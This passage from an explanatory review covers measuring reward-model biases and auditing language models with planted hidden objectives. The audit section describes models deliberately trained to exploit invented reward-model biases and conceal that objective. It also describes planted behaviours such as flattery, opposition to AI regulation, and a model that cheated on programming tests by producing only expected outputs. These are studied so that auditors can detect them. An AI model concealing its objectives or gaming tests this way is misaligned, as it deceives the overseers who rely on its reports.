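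Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right average effect under two assumptions. First, the unwanted edits must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the rewriter has to fix typos as often when it adds an attribute as when it removes one. Second, those edits must change the reward by an amount that doesn't depend on anything else in the answer. If the attribute raised the reward more in well-spelled answers than in badly spelled ones, the method would measure its effect in the corrected text, which may differ from its effect in the original.

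The researchers also tested the method on cases where they knew the approximate answer. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter itself should have almost no effect on the score. As they added more typos, the estimates from a simple comparison of averages and from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and made length increasingly correlated with positive reviews. The double-rewrite estimate of length's effect again stayed near zero.

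For several leading reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewrites did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing simple averages. One model, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases of FsfairX, including length. According to the double-rewrite estimate, it reduced length bias less than it seemed to and may have started to penalise complexity.

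Rewriting is cheap, at about $60 to produce both versions of 25,000 film reviews. It works only for attributes that a language model can change without changing much else, and a person still has to read the results. For instance, when the rewriter had to make a neutral question about folding clothes more negative, it produced "frustratingly square". The method's error intervals describe sampling variation among the answers for one trained reward model, so they do not show whether a retrained model would have the same preferences.

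### Explanations that fail when someone edits the text

A rewriting test can also check explanations that a language model proposes. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, show a language model two answers, tell it which one scored higher, and ask which behaviours earned the difference. A second model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The researchers used the results to train smaller models to write explanations that pass. These are the results for the best trained explainer on each reward model:

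| Reward model | GPT-4o's explanations that passed both edits | Trained explainer's that passed both | Trained explainer's that predicted the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B) | 35.0% | 41.4% | 86.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 45.3% | 87.5% |

If any change in the right direction counts, an edit with random effects would pass each half of the test about 50% of the time, and both halves about 25% of the time. GPT-4o's explanations did only moderately better. After training, the explanations nearly always predicted which answer the reward model preferred, but more than half still failed the editing test. The prediction was easier than it sounds because the explainer already had information about which answer had scored higher. He and colleagues rewrite each answer only once, so edits such as spelling corrections could make some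 explanations wrongly pass or fail.

Six possible biases were identified from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own context, broadening the topic, assertive phrasing, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. Some are subtle. For example, one edit makes the phrasing more assertive by changing "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

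To correct the biases, they added each one to rejected answers and trained the reward model further on this targeted data. Its score on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2. On a separate test of biased judgment, the targeted data raised the score by 5.5 points and ordinary data by only 1.1. The second result is better evidence that the six descriptions identified something the model had rewarded.

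Other recent work starts from a list of suspected biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and agreement. *One Bias After Another* tests five reward models. Three of them share a training method but start from different language models, so differences among those three can be traced to the starting model. For the simpler biases, the paper uses a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, to find a direction associated with the bias, then removes that direction and measures how the model's accuracy changes. Like the regressions on named attributes, these methods can't find a bias that nobody listed.

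### Auditing models with planted objectives

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective that the researchers had planted in a language model. They trained the model to believe in 52 invented biases of reward models and to exploit them, then trained it to conceal this. One invented bias was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

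This shows that auditors can sometimes discover a model's objective. But they examined a language model that had beliefs about reward models, not a reward model itself. They also didn't need to say how many points each bias was worth to find the objective.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, studied an open copy of the audited model with a simpler method. They compared its predictions on ordinary web text with those of the original Llama model and listed the tokens that training had boosted most. The list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "atomic", and its tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. An auditor could learn only the topic of a bias from many of these tokens, not the preference itself. The bias involving Kotlin, a programming language, was a penalty for one particular feature of it, which an auditor would still have to guess and test. The list also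 depended on the text used for the comparison. Colour words, which one of the biases concerned, appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

Kocher and colleagues also applied non-negative matrix factorization to a table of these changes, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token. They kept only the largest increases and set everything else to zero, which makes the table non-negative but discards everything that training made less likely. They tested this on a model trained on false facts about two subjects, baking cakes and writing comments in Python code. When they used five factors, one contained mostly baking words and another mostly coding words. A third contained fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the artificial training documents.

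The factorization recovered both planted subjects and a formatting habit that nobody had meant to plant. "Cake" was among the ten strongest tokens in each of these three factors, so the separation was incomplete. Both problems are familiar in air-pollution source apportionment.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on a larger set of models. Each of its 56 language models had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and each behaviour was planted in four ways. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the planted behaviour at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

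| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many varied openings that the model has to continue | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful cases, a second language model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own, the same techniques were no better than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. With one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 of 16 runs, but two of the prompting tools raised them to 15.

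The agent sometimes failed even when the autoencoder had found the right feature. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Average success across tools ranged from 51% for models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour to 22% for models that had learned from examples of it and then received stronger training to conceal it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may generally be easier to find than those that arise naturally. A test of reward attribution should therefore plant preferences in more than one way, for example by changing labels in some cases and adding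 new answers in others.

### A coverage test for reward attributions

Discovering a planted preference is easier than measuring it. To test the measurement and its error interval, an analyst needs the kind of coverage test that Paatero and colleagues ran with artificial air samples. For a reward model, it could work like this:

1. Take real pairs of answers and measure several features of each answer.
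2. Choose how many points each feature is worth.
3. Add up the points, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to generate a label for each pair.
4. Train a reward model on the text and the labels, without giving it the features or their values.
5. Apply the attribution method, and record an interval for each feature's effect.
6. Repeat with new labels and a new random seed, and count how many intervals contain the true value.

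Suppose a correct answer is worth 2 points, an example 1 point and bold text half a point. If answer A is correct and has bold text, and answer B has only an example, A leads by 1.5 points and the simulated labeler chooses it 82% of the time.

The true value in step 6 could be either the labelers' preference or the reward the trained network actually gives. Suppose the network adds only 1.4 points for correctness instead of 2 because training stopped early. An interval from 1.2 to 1.7 misses the labelers' preference but contains the network's value, so the test should report coverage for both. To measure the network's value without rewriting errors, the analyst can plant features that a program can add or remove exactly, such as bold text or a fixed closing sentence.

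A simple calculation shows what such a test could reveal about a method that ignores the correlation between two features. For intervals that should contain the truth 95% of the time, and with the large-sample formula given earlier for the standard error, the real coverage would be:

| Correlation between the features | Real coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 76% |
| 0.95 | 46% |
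| 0.99 | 22% |

The planted preferences should include other difficulties. One feature could be worth nothing, to see how often the method gives it points. Another could be missing from the analyst's list, or affect the reward only when the answer is correct. If the method discovers its own features, any planted feature without a match should count as a miss.

Parts of this test already exist. Reber and colleagues plotted 95% intervals for cases where the true effect was close to zero, but did not count how often repeated intervals contained the true effect. Beigi and colleagues compared recovered rewards with five known reward models, but only by their total scores. Shi and colleagues changed labels and retrained, but measured accuracy on benchmarks rather than the points due to each feature.

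With 100 repetitions, an estimated coverage of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious failure. Features from the same trained model don't count as separate repetitions, because their errors are related. If the intervals come from displacing the last set of weights, the whole test takes about as long as one bootstrap with 100 resamples. Testing bootstrap intervals would take 100 times as long, so it would make sense to start with much smaller reward models.
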